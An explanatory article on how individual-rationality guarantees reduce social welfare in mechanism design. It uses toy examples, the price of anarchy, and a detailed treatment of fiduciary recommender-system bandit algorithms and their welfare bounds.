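# How much social welfare individual guarantees can cost in mechanism design

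## What is being compared when a guarantee is said to cost welfare?

Mechanism design is the part of economics and game theory that deals with the rules by which a group of people reaches an outcome, such as who gets a donated kidney, whether a village digs a drain, or what a buyer pays a seller. Such a rule, called a *mechanism*, turns what the designer knows about the participants, or what they report about themselves, into an outcome. Leonid Hurwicz, whose papers of 1960 and 1972 founded the subject, pictured participants who send messages and a rule that assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to the economics prize that Hurwicz shared that year, compares such a mechanism to a machine that compiles and processes the messages.

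The usual goal for ranking mechanisms is *social welfare*, the sum of all participants' utilities. A person's utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for that person. By this measure, two outcomes with the same sum are equally good, however unevenly utility is distributed. The dissertation chapter *Mechanism Design* lists revenue as another common goal.

Designers therefore often add an *individual guarantee*, a promise to each participant that holds whatever happens to the others. The best known is *individual rationality*, also called the participation constraint. It requires that taking part be at least as good for each participant as the *default option*, which is what that person would get or choose if the mechanism did not exist. This guarantee helps keep people participating, since an auctioneer who charged losing bidders a large sum would soon drive bidders away.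 It can also protect trust. *Fiduciary Bandits* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2020), a study of recommender systems that learn by trying options out on their users, argues that users may feel betrayed by a system that knowingly steers them to something worse than they would have picked alone.

A guarantee rules out some outcomes, and the best of those that remain may have lower total welfare. The *welfare ratio* measures this loss as the highest welfare possible without the guarantee divided by the highest possible with it. A ratio of 1 means the guarantee causes no loss.

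### Ana and Ben

Suppose a designer is choosing a plan for two people, Ana and Ben. Plan X gives Ana 0 and Ben 10. Plan Y gives each of them 4. If the designer adopts neither plan, each gets the default of 3.

The totals are 10 for X, 8 for Y and 6 for the default, so a designer who has promised nothing picks X. Promising that nobody will do worse than the default rules out X, because Ana would get 0 instead of 3. The designer then picks Y, which has a higher total than the default. The welfare ratio is 10/8, or 1.25.

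The ratio of the highest welfare possible without the guarantee to the highest welfare possible with it cannot be below 1. Every outcome that satisfies the guarantee is also available to a designer who has promised nothing, so that designer's best outcome is at least as good. This holds whatever the outcomes are and however people behave, but only if both figures are optima. If a designer bound by a guarantee also chooses badly, part of the shortfall is due to the bad choice.

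A guarantee can lower welfare while improving other quantities. In an example from *Collective Upkeep* (2024), a paper on how a group maintains a shared resource, adding participation constraints leads to more frequent repairs and less time out of service. Welfare still does not rise above the *first best*, the optimum without incentive, participation or budget constraints. The *second best* is the optimum subject to such constraints. When people hold private information, the gap between the two includes the welfare lost in getting them to tell the truth as well as the welfare lost to the guarantee. To isolate the effect of the guarantee, one has to keep the incentive constraints in both the numerator and the denominator of the welfare ratio.

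Unlike other guarantees, individual rationality always has at least one outcome that satisfies it, as long as the designer can leave everybody with the default. If the guarantee is instead 5 each, an equal share of the best total, then neither X nor Y nor the default satisfies it, so the welfare ratio has no denominator.

### What moves the ratio

The welfare loss depends on the floor Ana is promised, but in this example it jumps rather than rising gradually. With the same plans, a floor of 0 leaves X available and the ratio at 1, while any floor above 0 and up to 4 eliminates X and raises the ratio to 1.25. A floor of 0.01 therefore reduces welfare as much as a floor of 4.

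That jump disappears if the designer only has to keep the promise on average. Suppose the designer picks X with probability p and Y with probability 1 − p. Ana then expects 4(1 − p), which is at least 3 as long as p is no more than 1/4. At p = 1/4 she expects exactly 3, Ben expects 5.5, and the total is 8.5, so the ratio falls to 10/8.5, about 1.18. With a floor of d in place of 3, the same calculation gives a best total of 10 − d/2, so a small floor now lowers the total only slightly. However, one time in four the draw at p = 1/4 picks X and Ana gets nothing, and she would have stayed with the default had she known the draw.

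Bahar and colleagues call a lottery of this kind a *portfolio*. In their model, as here, the best total is highest with no guarantee, the same or lower with a guarantee on average, and the same or lower again when every option the mechanism might recommend has to match the default.

Payments can remove the welfare cost. If the designer picks X and Ben pays Ana 3, she ends with 3 and he ends with 7. The total is still 10 and the ratio is 1. Any other payment from 3 to 7 would also work.

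This holds generally when money can be transferred. A lemma in *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (2011), which Endriss and colleagues first put in this form in 2003, states that some set of payments makes a deal individually rational exactly when the deal raises the total of utilities. Payments among the participants sum to zero, so if everyone gains more than they pay, the gains must sum to more than zero. Conversely, if the gains sum to more than zero, payments can spread the surplus so that nobody loses. *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives an explicit rule for spreading it, in a setting where people keep adjusting their choices over time. Each person receives a chosen share of the surplus over the baseline, plus their baseline utility, minus the utility the plan gives them directly.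 For Ana and Ben the surplus is 10 − 6 = 4. If each has a half share, Ana receives 2 + 3 − 0 = 5 and Ben receives 2 + 3 − 10 = −5, so they end with 5 apiece. If Ben's share is the whole surplus, he pays 3.

| What the designer has promised | Best total | Welfare ratio | Share of the optimum | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| At least 3 each, whichever plan comes up | 8 | 1.25 | 80% | 20% |
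| At least 3 each on average over a draw | 8.5 | 1.18 | 85% | 15% |
| At least 3 each, and Ben may pay Ana | 10 | 1 | 100% | 0% |

The result with payments assumes that the designer knows what each plan is worth to each person. If only Ana knows how good her default is, she has a reason to exaggerate it. If she holds out for 8, Ben is left with 2 and refuses the deal. A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if no participant gains by misreporting (or, in a recommender system, by ignoring the recommendation). The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports that Hurwicz proved in 1972 that, in a standard exchange economy, no incentive-compatible mechanism that satisfies the participation constraint yields Pareto-optimal outcomes, in which nobody can gain without somebody losing. So when values are private, a guarantee can reduce welfare even if payments are unrestricted.

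### Ratios, shares and percentages

Authors report the same loss in different ways. A welfare ratio of r means that the outcome achieves 1/r of the optimal welfare, which is a relative loss of 1 − 1/r. Conversely, a relative loss of L corresponds to a ratio of 1/(1 − L). A ratio of 1.25 is thus a loss of 20 percent, though it is easily misread as 25 percent. This error is small when the ratio is near 1. *The Price of Fairness*, by Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, uses the relative loss, which lies between 0 and 1. For large ratios, the choice of measure affects how a result looks, because ratios of 10 and 100 become losses of 90 and 99 percent.

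The ratio also depends on where the utility scale has its zero. If we count only gains over the default, plan X adds 4 to the total and plan Y adds 2, so the ratio for the strict guarantee rises from 1.25 to 2, even though Ana's and Ben's situations have not changed. A ratio of total welfare therefore cannot be compared directly with a ratio of gains from trade.

Each problem has its own welfare ratio, but theorems usually concern a whole family of problems. The *worst-case ratio* is the largest welfare ratio in the family. Suppose that Ben's reward under X may be any number up to 20, with everything else as before. The guarantee always excludes X, so the designer bound by it always gets welfare 8, and the worst-case ratio is 20/8 = 2.5. With no cap on Ben's reward, the ratio can be arbitrarily large. A single problem with a ratio of at least r proves that the worst-case ratio is at least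 r, but proving that it is at most r requires a bound that holds for every problem in the family.

The *typical-case ratio* is the ratio for problems drawn from a stated distribution or taken from real data. Suppose Ben's reward under X is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20. Two times in five it falls below 8, and a designer would choose Y even without the guarantee. The best total averages 11.6 without the guarantee and 8 with it, a ratio of 1.45. The same guarantee can therefore have a worst-case ratio of 2.5 and a typical-case ratio of 1.45.

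With many problems, "the typical ratio" is ambiguous. One can average the welfare with and without the guarantee and then divide, or divide in each problem and then average the ratios. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In the first, Ana and Ben face the plans above, and the totals are 10 without the guarantee and 8 with it. In the second, the best plan satisfies everybody, and the total is 80 either way. The average of the two ratios, 1.25 and 1, is 1.125, while the ratio of the averages is 45/44, about 1.02. If the first situation instead has the larger stakes, with totals of 100 and 80, and the second is worth 8 either way, the average of the ratios stays at 1.125 but the ratio of the averages rises to 54/44, about 1.23.

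The ratio of averages measures how much welfare a society loses overall, so it gives more weight to problems where more is at stake. The average of ratios weights all problems equally. Converting between conventions after averaging can also give the wrong figure. In the first pair of situations, the average share of the optimum is 90 percent, which inverts to 1.11, but the average of the inverses is 1.125.

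The figures in Bahar and colleagues are ratios of averages, because each welfare in them is an expectation over the unknown rewards. Their bad cases are bad because of the probability distributions the rewards come from, not because of an unlucky draw from a harmless distribution.

### The price of anarchy

The *price of anarchy*, the best-known ratio of this kind in game theory, instead compares the social optimum with the worst *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only their own choice. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, who make this comparison in *Worst-case Equilibria* (2009, the journal version of a 1999 paper), first called it the coordination ratio. In their simplest example, two people each send one unit of traffic over one of two identical links. If each tosses a coin to choose a link, neither can do better by choosing differently,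 so this is an equilibrium. Half the time both pick the same link, which then carries 2 units, and otherwise each link carries 1, so the expected load on the busier link is 1.5. The optimum is to send one person's traffic over each link, for a load of 1, so the price of anarchy is 3/2.

In that example, no one is guaranteed anything. The loss comes from the lack of a designer with what Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, calls "dictatorial control over everyone's actions". The welfare ratio compares the best outcome a designer can choose under the guarantee with the best outcome overall, whereas the price of anarchy compares the worst equilibrium with the optimum.

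The price of anarchy and the welfare ratio can differ widely for Ana and Ben. In a game with no designer, each of them names X, Y or neither, and a plan takes effect only if both name it. If both name neither plan, no one can change the outcome alone, so the default is an equilibrium outcome. Total welfare is then 6, and the price of anarchy is 10/6, about 1.67. The welfare ratio for the strict guarantee is 1.25, because a designer can impose Y without the risk that Ana and Ben fail to agree.

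Conventions for stating the price of anarchy also differ. When participants maximize payoffs rather than minimize costs, Roughgarden states it as a fraction of the optimum, so his bound of 1/2 for one class of such games corresponds to a ratio of 2 when the optimum is divided by the welfare achieved.

### "Ex ante" and "ex post"

Economists distinguish three stages at which welfare can be evaluated, according to what people know. *Ex ante* is before anyone has learned their own private information, such as what a house is worth to them; *interim* is when each person knows their own but not the others'; *ex post* is when all of it is known. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compare six concepts of efficiency that differ in this stage and in whether they take incentive constraints into account. The stages also apply to individual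 rationality. In the dissertation chapter *Mechanism Design*, an interim guarantee ensures that participants do not expect to be worse off by taking part, given what they know, but they may still end up worse off. An ex post guarantee protects them whatever the others' private information is.

In the bandit literature, which studies how to choose repeatedly among options whose rewards one learns only by trying them, Bahar and colleagues use "ex-ante" and "ex-post" to mean before and after the mechanism's own lottery selects an option. Their ex-ante individual rationality is a guarantee on average, requiring the lottery's expected reward to be at least as high as the default's. Their ex-post individual rationality applies to each recommendation, requiring every option the lottery might select to have an expected reward at least as high as the default's. Even this stricter guarantee covers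 only expected rewards, so a recommended option may still turn out badly.

By the bandit definitions, the lottery that gives Ana plan X one time in four is individually rational ex ante but not ex post, because X alone gives her less than the default. By the definitions in *Mechanism Design*, the same lottery is individually rational ex post, because that chapter's ex post condition still averages over the mechanism's own randomness, and Ana and Ben have no private information left to reveal.

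## How much can be lost when a system must protect each user while it is still learning?

The designer in Ana and Ben's case knew what each plan was worth to each of them. A recommender system often has to learn this by having someone try an option. A navigation app learns how congested a side road is when a driver takes it. If the road is slow, that driver loses time, but later drivers benefit from what the app learned. This trade-off is the subject of the bandit literature, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". To *explore* is to try an option to learn about it, and to *exploit* is to choose what already looks best.

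A guarantee to each user limits how much a mechanism can explore, and the resulting welfare loss extends beyond the users it protects. If the mechanism never tries an option, it never learns how good that option is, so every later user may end up with something worse.

### The model

Bahar and colleagues set up a simple version of the problem, with K options and n users who arrive one after another. Each option's reward is a whole number from 0 to H, drawn independently of the others before the first user arrives. Everyone knows the distributions the rewards are drawn from, but nobody knows the rewards in advance. An option gives every user the same reward, so one trial reveals it. The mechanism sees what all earlier users tried and received, while a user sees only their own recommendation. For now, suppose users follow their recommendations.

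Without the mechanism, each user would pick the option with the highest expected reward, so that option is everybody's default. The others are numbered from 2 to K in order of expected reward.

A mechanism that guarantees nothing to individual users can send one user to each of the K options and everyone else to the best one. Only the first K users can lose from this, and their loss averaged over all n users becomes negligible as n grows. Long-run welfare per user is therefore the expected value of the highest of the K rewards. The welfare ratios below compare long-run welfare per user.

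### Three guarantees

Two of the guarantees are already familiar. The guarantee on average applies to the mechanism's lottery as a whole, and the stricter guarantee for each recommendation applies to every option in the lottery. Both must hold whatever the mechanism has learned so far. The *delegate* guarantee is the strictest. It requires the mechanism to do what the user would do with the mechanism's knowledge, which is to take the option with the highest expected reward. Only a *greedy* rule, which always exploits, satisfies it.

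A greedy rule may never try the better option. Slivkins (2021), in *Exploration and Persuasion*, considers two options with average rewards between 0 and 1, where individual trials may be noisy. The probability that a greedy rule never tries the less promising option is at least the difference between the rewards expected from the two options at the start. If that difference is 0.1, the less promising option has at least a 10% chance of never being tried, even though it may be the better one.

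The highest achievable welfare cannot rise as the guarantee tightens, because every mechanism that meets a stricter guarantee also meets the looser ones. A delegate that always picks the option with the highest expected reward satisfies the guarantee for each recommendation, because that option is at least as good as the default. If every option in a lottery is at least as good as the default, so is their average.

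All three floors change as the mechanism learns. If the default has strictly the highest expected reward, the first user must get it. After that trial, the floor is the reward the default gave. The mechanism can then explore a lot if that reward was low, but hardly at all if it was high.

Bahar and colleagues illustrate this with three options. Each option's reward is a whole number drawn uniformly from 0 to 30 for the default, 0 to 20 for option 2 and 0 to 10 for option 3, so the expected rewards are 15, 10 and 5. If the default pays more than 10, the mechanism is not allowed to explore at all. If it pays 5 or less, the mechanism is allowed to try both other options outright.

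Suppose instead that it gives a reward of 8. Option 2, whose expected reward is 10, is still allowed on its own, but option 3, whose expected reward is 5, is not. A portfolio can include both. If the mechanism recommends option 3 with probability q and option 2 otherwise, the user's expected reward is 10 − 5q, which is at least 8 when q is at most 0.4.

The mixture helps because it uses option 2 while option 2's value is still unknown. If the mechanism tries option 2 alone and it pays 8 or less, which happens with probability 9/21, no option can then offset option 3's low expected reward, so the mechanism never learns what option 3 pays. The mixture tries option 3 first 40 percent of the time and can still try option 2 afterwards, which raises the chance of eventually trying both from 57 to 74 percent. That chance is zero when the guarantee applies to each recommendation, because option 3's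 expected reward is below 8.

Averaging over everything the default might pay gives the long-run welfare for the whole example.

| Guarantee | Best long-run reward per user | Welfare ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.53 | 1 |
| On average | 17.27 | 1.015 |
| For each recommendation | 17.26 | 1.016 |
| Delegate | 17.24 | 1.017 |

Each of the three guarantees reduces welfare by less than 2 percent here. Nearly all of the loss comes from cases in which the default's reward is between 11 and 19. Option 2 might have a higher reward in those cases, but even the loosest guarantee prevents the mechanism from testing this.

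### The best algorithm under the guarantee on average

Bahar and colleagues construct a three-phase mechanism, Fiduciary Explore & Exploit, whose welfare approaches the highest possible under the guarantee that holds on average.

1. **Primary exploration.** The first user gets the default, which pays some reward R. The mechanism then draws untried options from portfolios whose expected reward is at least R. It stops when some option pays more than R, or when no permitted portfolio remains.
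2. **Secondary exploration.** If an option has paid B, more than R, the mechanism uses it to finance trials of the rest. It tries an option outright if its expected reward m is at least R. Otherwise it recommends that option with probability (B − R)/(B − m) and the option that paid B the rest of the time, so the user expects exactly R. It repeats this until the draw falls on the untried option, and skips any option that cannot pay more than the best found so far.
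3. **Exploitation.** All remaining users get the best option found.

The mechanism has to plan in the first phase, because the order of trials affects which options it can ever reach. There are infinitely many permitted portfolios, but Bahar and colleagues prove that the mechanism needs only those with at most two options. Any permitted portfolio is a lottery over these, and its value is the average of theirs, so at least one of them is as good as the original portfolio. The mechanism can therefore compare a finite list of these portfolios, working backwards from the situations in which exploration ends.

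In a worked example, four options have rewards spread evenly from 0 up to 40, 30, 20 and 10, so their expected rewards are 20, 15, 10 and 5. The default gives a reward of 6. The optimal plan opens with a portfolio of options 2 and 4 that puts a weight of 0.9 on option 4, which has the lowest expected reward. Options 2 and 3 would be acceptable by themselves, but option 4 falls below the default and can be tried only alongside a better option. Option 2's high expected reward can make up the shortfall while its actual reward is still unknown. If the draw falls on option 4, the mechanism can try options 2 and 3 on their own later.

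Suppose instead that the mechanism draws option 2, and that option yields 3. The next portfolio combines options 3 and 4 with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. If the mechanism then draws option 3 and that option yields 7, primary exploration ends, because 7 is more than 6. The mechanism then gives each new user option 4 with probability (7 − 6)/(7 − 5), or one half, until one of them receives it. If option 4 yields 2, every later user gets option 3.

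Primary exploration takes at most K users. Because rewards are whole numbers, B exceeds R by at least 1 in secondary exploration, and B − m is at most H. Each attempt therefore succeeds with probability at least 1/H, and exploring an option takes at most H attempts on average. The two phases together involve at most K + KH users on average, each of whom expects to give up at most H compared with the long-run reward. The welfare shortfall per user is therefore at most of order KH²/n. With K = H = 10 it is at most 1,100/n, or about a thousandth of a point with a million users.

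No mechanism that keeps the guarantee can do better in the long run. Bahar and colleagues prove this by supposing that an oracle reveals the best option as soon as such a mechanism finds anything better than the default. Even with this help, the mechanism cannot exceed the value of the optimal plan for primary exploration.

### A faster algorithm

The number of steps needed to compute that plan grows as 2^K·K²·H², because the mechanism may have to consider every possible set of untried options. With 20 options, there are more than a million such sets. For problems that meet one condition, *Efficient Individually Rational Recommender System under Stochastic Order* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2025) reduces the growth to K log K, the same rate as sorting a list.

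The condition applies only to the options that look worse than the default. For any two of them, one must be at least as likely as the other to exceed any given threshold. This is called *first-order stochastic dominance*, and it holds, for example, among bell-shaped distributions with the same spread. Some options can look better than the default because, in the 2025 model, the default's reward is known from the start and all rewards are measured relative to it.

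Under this condition a simple rule is optimal. The mechanism pairs any untried option that looks better than the default with the best-looking untried option that looks worse, and weights them so that the user's expected reward equals the default's. Once a trial shows that an option yields more than the default, the mechanism uses that option to offset expected losses from the remaining trials, as in the older algorithm.

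The mechanism can use any better-looking option because the probability that primary exploration tries every option is the same whatever pairs the mechanism chooses, a result the 2025 paper calls the Equivalence Lemma. Suppose four options have expected rewards 2 above, 1 above, 1 below and 2 below the default. If the mechanism first pairs the option 2 above with the one 1 below, it tries the inferior option with probability 2/3. If it first pairs the option 1 above with the one 2 below, that probability is only 1/3. In both cases, the chance of eventually trying all four options is 1/2.

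The order of trials therefore matters only for what the mechanism has seen when exploration stops early. Of two inferior options, the one with the higher expected reward is easier to include in a portfolio. Under the ordering condition, it is also more likely to beat the default, which would let the mechanism explore every other option. Without the condition, one option may be easier to include while the other is more likely to beat the default, and Bahar and colleagues give examples in which the simple rule is no longer optimal. They conjecture that a modified ranking would work. It multiplies an option's chance of beating the default by the best reward to be expected if it does, then divides by how far the option's expected reward lies below the default.

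The faster algorithm leaves the welfare ratio as it was. It only makes the best mechanism practical when there are many options.

### The worst case

In the example with expected rewards of 15, 10 and 5, the guarantee reduced welfare by about 1.5 percent. Bahar and colleagues construct another example in which the same guarantee eliminates most of the welfare.

The default gives a reward of 1 with certainty. Each of the other K − 1 options gives H with probability 1/H − ε and nothing otherwise, where ε is a tiny positive number, so its expected reward is 1 − εH, just under 1. Any portfolio that includes one of these options therefore has an expected reward below 1, so the mechanism can never explore, and every user gets 1.

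Without the guarantee, the mechanism tries everything. As ε shrinks towards zero, the chance that all K − 1 long shots fail approaches (1 − 1/H)^(K−1), and users then fall back on the default's 1. Otherwise they get H. The long-run welfare approaches

H·[1 − (1 − 1/H)^(K−1)] + (1 − 1/H)^(K−1) = H − (H − 1)(1 − 1/H)^(K−1).

Since H − 1 equals H(1 − 1/H), this simplifies to H·[1 − (1 − 1/H)^K]. Welfare with the guarantee is 1, so this expression is also the welfare ratio. For K = H = 10 it is 10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 6.5. Bahar and colleagues prove a slightly weaker bound in Proposition 2, that the ratio is at least H(1 − e^(−K/H)), which is about 6.3 for the same values.

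| | H = 10 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| K = 2 | 1.9 | 1.99 |
| K = 10 | 6.5 | 9.6 |
| K = 100 | just under 10 | 63.4 |

In this construction, the guarantee protects each user from only a very small loss. With H = 10 and ε = 0.001, a long shot has an expected reward of 0.99. The nine users who would explore would each lose 0.01 in expectation, and the long-run reward of everyone after them would rise from 1 to about 6.5. For Ana and Ben, a small floor reduced welfare only a little when it was promised on average, because Plan Y gave Ana more than the floor and so left room for some of Plan X. Here no option has an expected reward above the guarantee, so averaging does not help.

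One upper limit on the ratio is H, which follows directly from the definitions. Suppose a mechanism tries the default first. If the default pays 0, the mechanism explores every option. Otherwise it recommends the default forever. This keeps the guarantee, since no option can have a negative expected reward. When the default pays 0, the mechanism does as well in the long run as one with no guarantee. When the default pays at least 1, it secures at least 1 per user, while no mechanism can secure more than H. The unconstrained optimum is therefore at most H times this mechanism's reward in every case, and so also on average.

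The ratio also cannot exceed K. The highest of K rewards is never more than their sum, and no option has a higher expected reward than the default, so the unconstrained optimum is at most K times the default's expected reward. The guarantee gives every user at least the default's expected reward. With two options, the guarantee can therefore at most halve welfare, however large the rewards are.

As the number of long shots grows, the ratio in the construction gets arbitrarily close to H, so the limit of H is tight. This limit depends on rewards being whole numbers, which makes H the ratio of the largest reward to the smallest positive one. If the default's reward could be 0.1 instead of 1, with the long shots adjusted to match, the ratio could be ten times as large. The ratio also depends on where zero is on the reward scale. If every reward in the example with K = H = 10 were 1 point higher,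 the ratio would fall from 6.5 to about 3.8.

The ratio can be high only when the default is modest and nearly certain, the alternatives are almost as good on average, and rewards are concentrated in rare large prizes. Bahar and colleagues prove that the ratio is at most 8/7 when rewards are spread evenly over the scale and the default is only slightly better.

### What tightening the guarantee costs

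A guarantee that holds on average lets the system offset trials of a doubtful option with a good one, but a guarantee for each recommendation does not. Proposition 3 of Bahar and colleagues shows how much this offsetting can be worth. In their construction, the default yields H with probability slightly above 1/(H − 1) and 1 otherwise, so its expected reward is just over 2. Option 2 always yields 2. The remaining K − 2 options are the same long shots as before, with expected rewards just under 1.

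Suppose the default pays 1. Both guarantees allow option 2, which then pays 2. The guarantee for each recommendation blocks the long shots, because each has an expected payoff just below 1, so users get 2 forever. The guarantee on average lets the mechanism mix option 2 with a long shot. The user's expected payoff needs to be only 1, so the long shot can have nearly all the weight, and the mechanism soon tries every long shot.

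For K = H = 10, long-run welfare is about 6.9 when the guarantee must hold on average and 2.9 when it must hold for each recommendation, a ratio of 2.4. The guarantee on average does not reduce long-run welfare here, because the mechanism eventually tries every option that could improve on what it has. The entire loss comes from requiring the guarantee for each recommendation.

Bahar and colleagues state that the ratio is at least (H + 2)/3 × (1 − e^(−(K−2)/H)), which is 2.2 for these values. Their proof omits the probability that the default yields a reward of 1. With that probability included, the construction gives a ratio of H(H − 1)/(3H − 4) when there are very many options. For H = 10, this is 3.5, compared with 4 from the stated bound. The loss still grows roughly as H/3.

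Proposition 4 compares the guarantee for each recommendation with the delegate guarantee. The default now gives a reward of 2 with probability just over one half and otherwise 0. Option 2 always gives 1, and each remaining option has a small chance of a large reward, with an average slightly below 1. If the default gives 2, neither guarantee allows any exploring. If it gives 0, the guarantee for each recommendation allows the system to recommend any option, since none has an expected reward below 0. A delegate must still take option 2, because it has the highest expected reward.

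Delegated users therefore get 2 half the time and 1 half the time, or 1.5 on average. With K = H = 10, the looser guarantee yields about 4.1, which is 2.7 times as much. The bound in the proposition, H/3 × (1 − e^(−(K−2)/H)), is lower, at 1.8. The guarantee for each recommendation compares an untried option with the default, so a disappointing default leads to exploration, whereas the delegate guarantee compares it with the best option known, so a mediocre option whose value is known is enough to stop the search.

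Even when these losses multiply, the unconstrained optimum in any single problem is at most K times the best a delegate can do. The argument that gave the limit of K applies to all three guarantees, because even a delegate secures the default's expected reward for every user.

### When users can refuse

So far users have followed every recommendation. If they are free to refuse, the mechanism must also be incentive compatible, meaning that each recommendation is good given what the user knows. The individual guarantees instead require it to be good given all the information the mechanism has. A mechanism that sends one user in a thousand to an option that is worse in expectation, given the mechanism's information, can be incentive compatible because no user can tell whether they are the one. But it breaks all three guarantees if the lottery for that user averages less than the default.

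In some problems, a mechanism cannot persuade users to explore. In the construction for Proposition 2, every user knows that the default gives a reward of 1 and that a long shot averages less. Nobody would take a long shot, so a mechanism without any guarantee also yields 1 per user. If incentive constraints apply both with and without the guarantee, the welfare ratio is therefore 1, not 6.5.

Bahar and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that, for any two options, the one with the higher expected reward has some chance of paying less than the other's expected reward. A small change to the construction satisfies this assumption. With K = H = 10, let the default pay 0 with probability 0.01 and 1 otherwise, and let each long shot pay 10 with probability just under 0.099. The best long-run welfare then averages about 6.5 without the guarantee and 1.05 with it, a ratio of about 6.2. The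 guarantee again causes nearly all of the loss, because incentive-compatible mechanisms can reach both figures when there are enough users.

Their incentive-compatible version of the algorithm hides exploration by mixing exploratory recommendations with others. The first user gets the default. The next K − 1 users get the greedy choice if the default paid less than every other option's expected reward, and the default otherwise. The mechanism then divides the remaining users into blocks of equal size. In each block, one randomly chosen user gets the original algorithm's recommendation. The others get the greedy choice if the mechanism has found something better than the default, and the default if it has not. Once the original algorithm has finished exploring, everyone gets its final choice.

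A user who receives an unfamiliar recommendation may be the explorer, who could lose up to H, or one of the many others, for whom the recommendation means that the option is the best known. Suppose that, for each option, with probability at least γ every other option's reward is more than ξ below that option's expected reward. Blocks of about H/(ξγ) users are then large enough for the likely gain to outweigh the risk. In the modified example, γ can be 0.004 and ξ 0.9, which gives blocks of 2,779 users. Exploration that would occupy at most 110 users on average now takes up to about 306,000.

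The shortfall per user rises accordingly, from order KH²/n to order KH³/(nξγ). It still disappears as n grows, so in the long run incentive compatibility reduces welfare no further than the guarantee already does. The delay can shrink if users do not know their place in the queue. Bahar and colleagues show that the original algorithm is incentive compatible without modification when every order of arrival is equally likely and there are enough users. This works because each option gets at most a few exploratory recommendations and, if it proves best, many later ones.

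When users are unsure of their place in the sequence, the mechanism also needs to know less about them. Bahar and colleagues assume that the users and the mechanism all agree on the reward distributions. Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration*, drop this assumption. Their users may disagree with one another, and the mechanism need not know what any of them believes. Each user must be unsure of their position within a range somewhat wider than the square root of the total number of users, and must think that every option has some real chance of being the best. Following the recommendations is then approximately optimal for each user if the others do so too. The mechanism only needs to ensure that, over any long stretch of users, replacing one recommended option with another throughout would not have brought much more reward. Some existing learning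 algorithms already have this property.

Sellke and Slivkins (2020), in *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration*, call the performance lost to incentive compatibility the *price of incentives*. In their setting rewards are noisy and there is no individual guarantee. In early mechanisms, this loss was a multiplicative factor. Slivkins describes one that explores with a small fixed probability and therefore learns correspondingly more slowly throughout. How small that probability must be depends on what users believe. Suppose the default's average reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the other option has an expected reward of 0.4, and one trial of the default reveals its value. His condition then allows at most about one user in 38 to explore.

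Sellke and Slivkins show that the loss can be limited to a one-off delay. They study Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm. For each user, it draws one possible set of rewards from its current probability distribution and recommends the option with the highest reward in that draw. The algorithm becomes incentive compatible once the mechanism has tried every option a fixed number of times, so all of the loss occurs in the rounds needed to collect those first trials.

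An incentive-compatible mechanism can need a very large number of rounds to be sure of trying an option. Users accept an option only if it is at least as good as the alternatives, on average, over all the occasions on which the mechanism recommends it. Suppose a mechanism is sure to try an option at least once within T users. Among those users, it recommends the option at least once when the option is worse than the default, and at most T times when it is better. T times the option's expected advantage must therefore be at least its expected disadvantage. If the expected advantage is 0.0005 and the expected disadvantage is 0.1, the mechanism needs at least 200 rounds to be sure of trying the option.

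Sellke and Slivkins find that the number of rounds typically grows polynomially with the number of options but exponentially with the strength of users' beliefs, which can be thought of as the number of past observations the beliefs are worth. If users hold strong beliefs about only one familiar option, the number of rounds grows only polynomially with the strength of those beliefs. This result is favorable for a recommender system whose users know their default well but know little about the alternatives.

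Incentive compatibility thus requires extra samples and extra time. The resulting loss per user tends to zero as the number of users grows, unless beliefs rule out an option altogether, in which case no incentive-compatible mechanism ever tries it. The loss from an individual guarantee does not shrink in this way. In the modified example, the loss from incentive compatibility falls on roughly the first 306,000 users, while the guarantee reduces welfare by a factor of about 6.2 for as long as the system runs.

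## Which reward distributions keep that loss small?

The guarantee on average reduced welfare by about 1.5 percent in the example with three evenly spread options, and by a factor of 6.5 in the example with a sure default and rare large prizes. The rule was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the reward distributions.

### Rewards spread evenly

Proposition 7 of Bahar and colleagues covers options that are nearly identical beforehand. Each option's reward is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to H, except that the default has a tiny extra probability ε of paying H, which makes it everybody's first choice. The welfare ratio is then at most 8/7 plus a term that vanishes with ε, however many options there are.

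The proof considers two cases, each about equally likely, based on the default's reward, R, which the mechanism learns from the first user. Every alternative has an expected reward of H/2. If R is above H/2, every portfolio of untried options averages less than R, so the mechanism can try nothing more and all later users get R, which averages 3H/4 in this case. If R is at most H/2, the mechanism can try every option outright and then give everyone the best.

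Without the guarantee, users get the highest of K evenly spread rewards, which averages H·K/(K + 1). With it, they get at least

½ · 3H/4 + ½ · H·(K − 1)/K.

This is a lower bound because the second term counts only the K − 1 alternatives and ignores R. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that the ratio is at most 8K²/(7K² + 3K − 4). This bound is 16/15 (about 1.07) for two options and about 1.10 for ten, and it approaches 8/7 (about 1.14) as K grows. With very many options, someone is almost certain to find a reward close to H. The unconstrained mechanism then delivers about H, while the guaranteed one delivers about H half the time and 3H/4 on average the other half, for an overall average of 7H/8.

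Keeping R in the calculation gives the exact value for two options. With rewards measured as fractions of H, the better of two evenly spread rewards averages 2/3, or 32/48. Under the guarantee, the case where R is above one half contributes ½ × 3/4 = 18/48. If R is a lower number x, the mechanism tries the other option and keeps the better of the two, which averages 1/2 + x²/2. Averaged over x from 0 to one half, that is 13/24, so this case contributes 13/48. The total with the guarantee is 31/48, and the ratio of the two averages is 32/31, about 1.03, which is half the loss the bound allows.

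Bahar and colleagues treat the whole-number scale as continuous. This slightly overstates the loss on short scales, because R can equal H/2 exactly, and a tie allows exploration. On a scale from 0 to 10, the two-option ratio is 825/805, about 1.025, and the ratio for very many options is 1.10 instead of 1.14.

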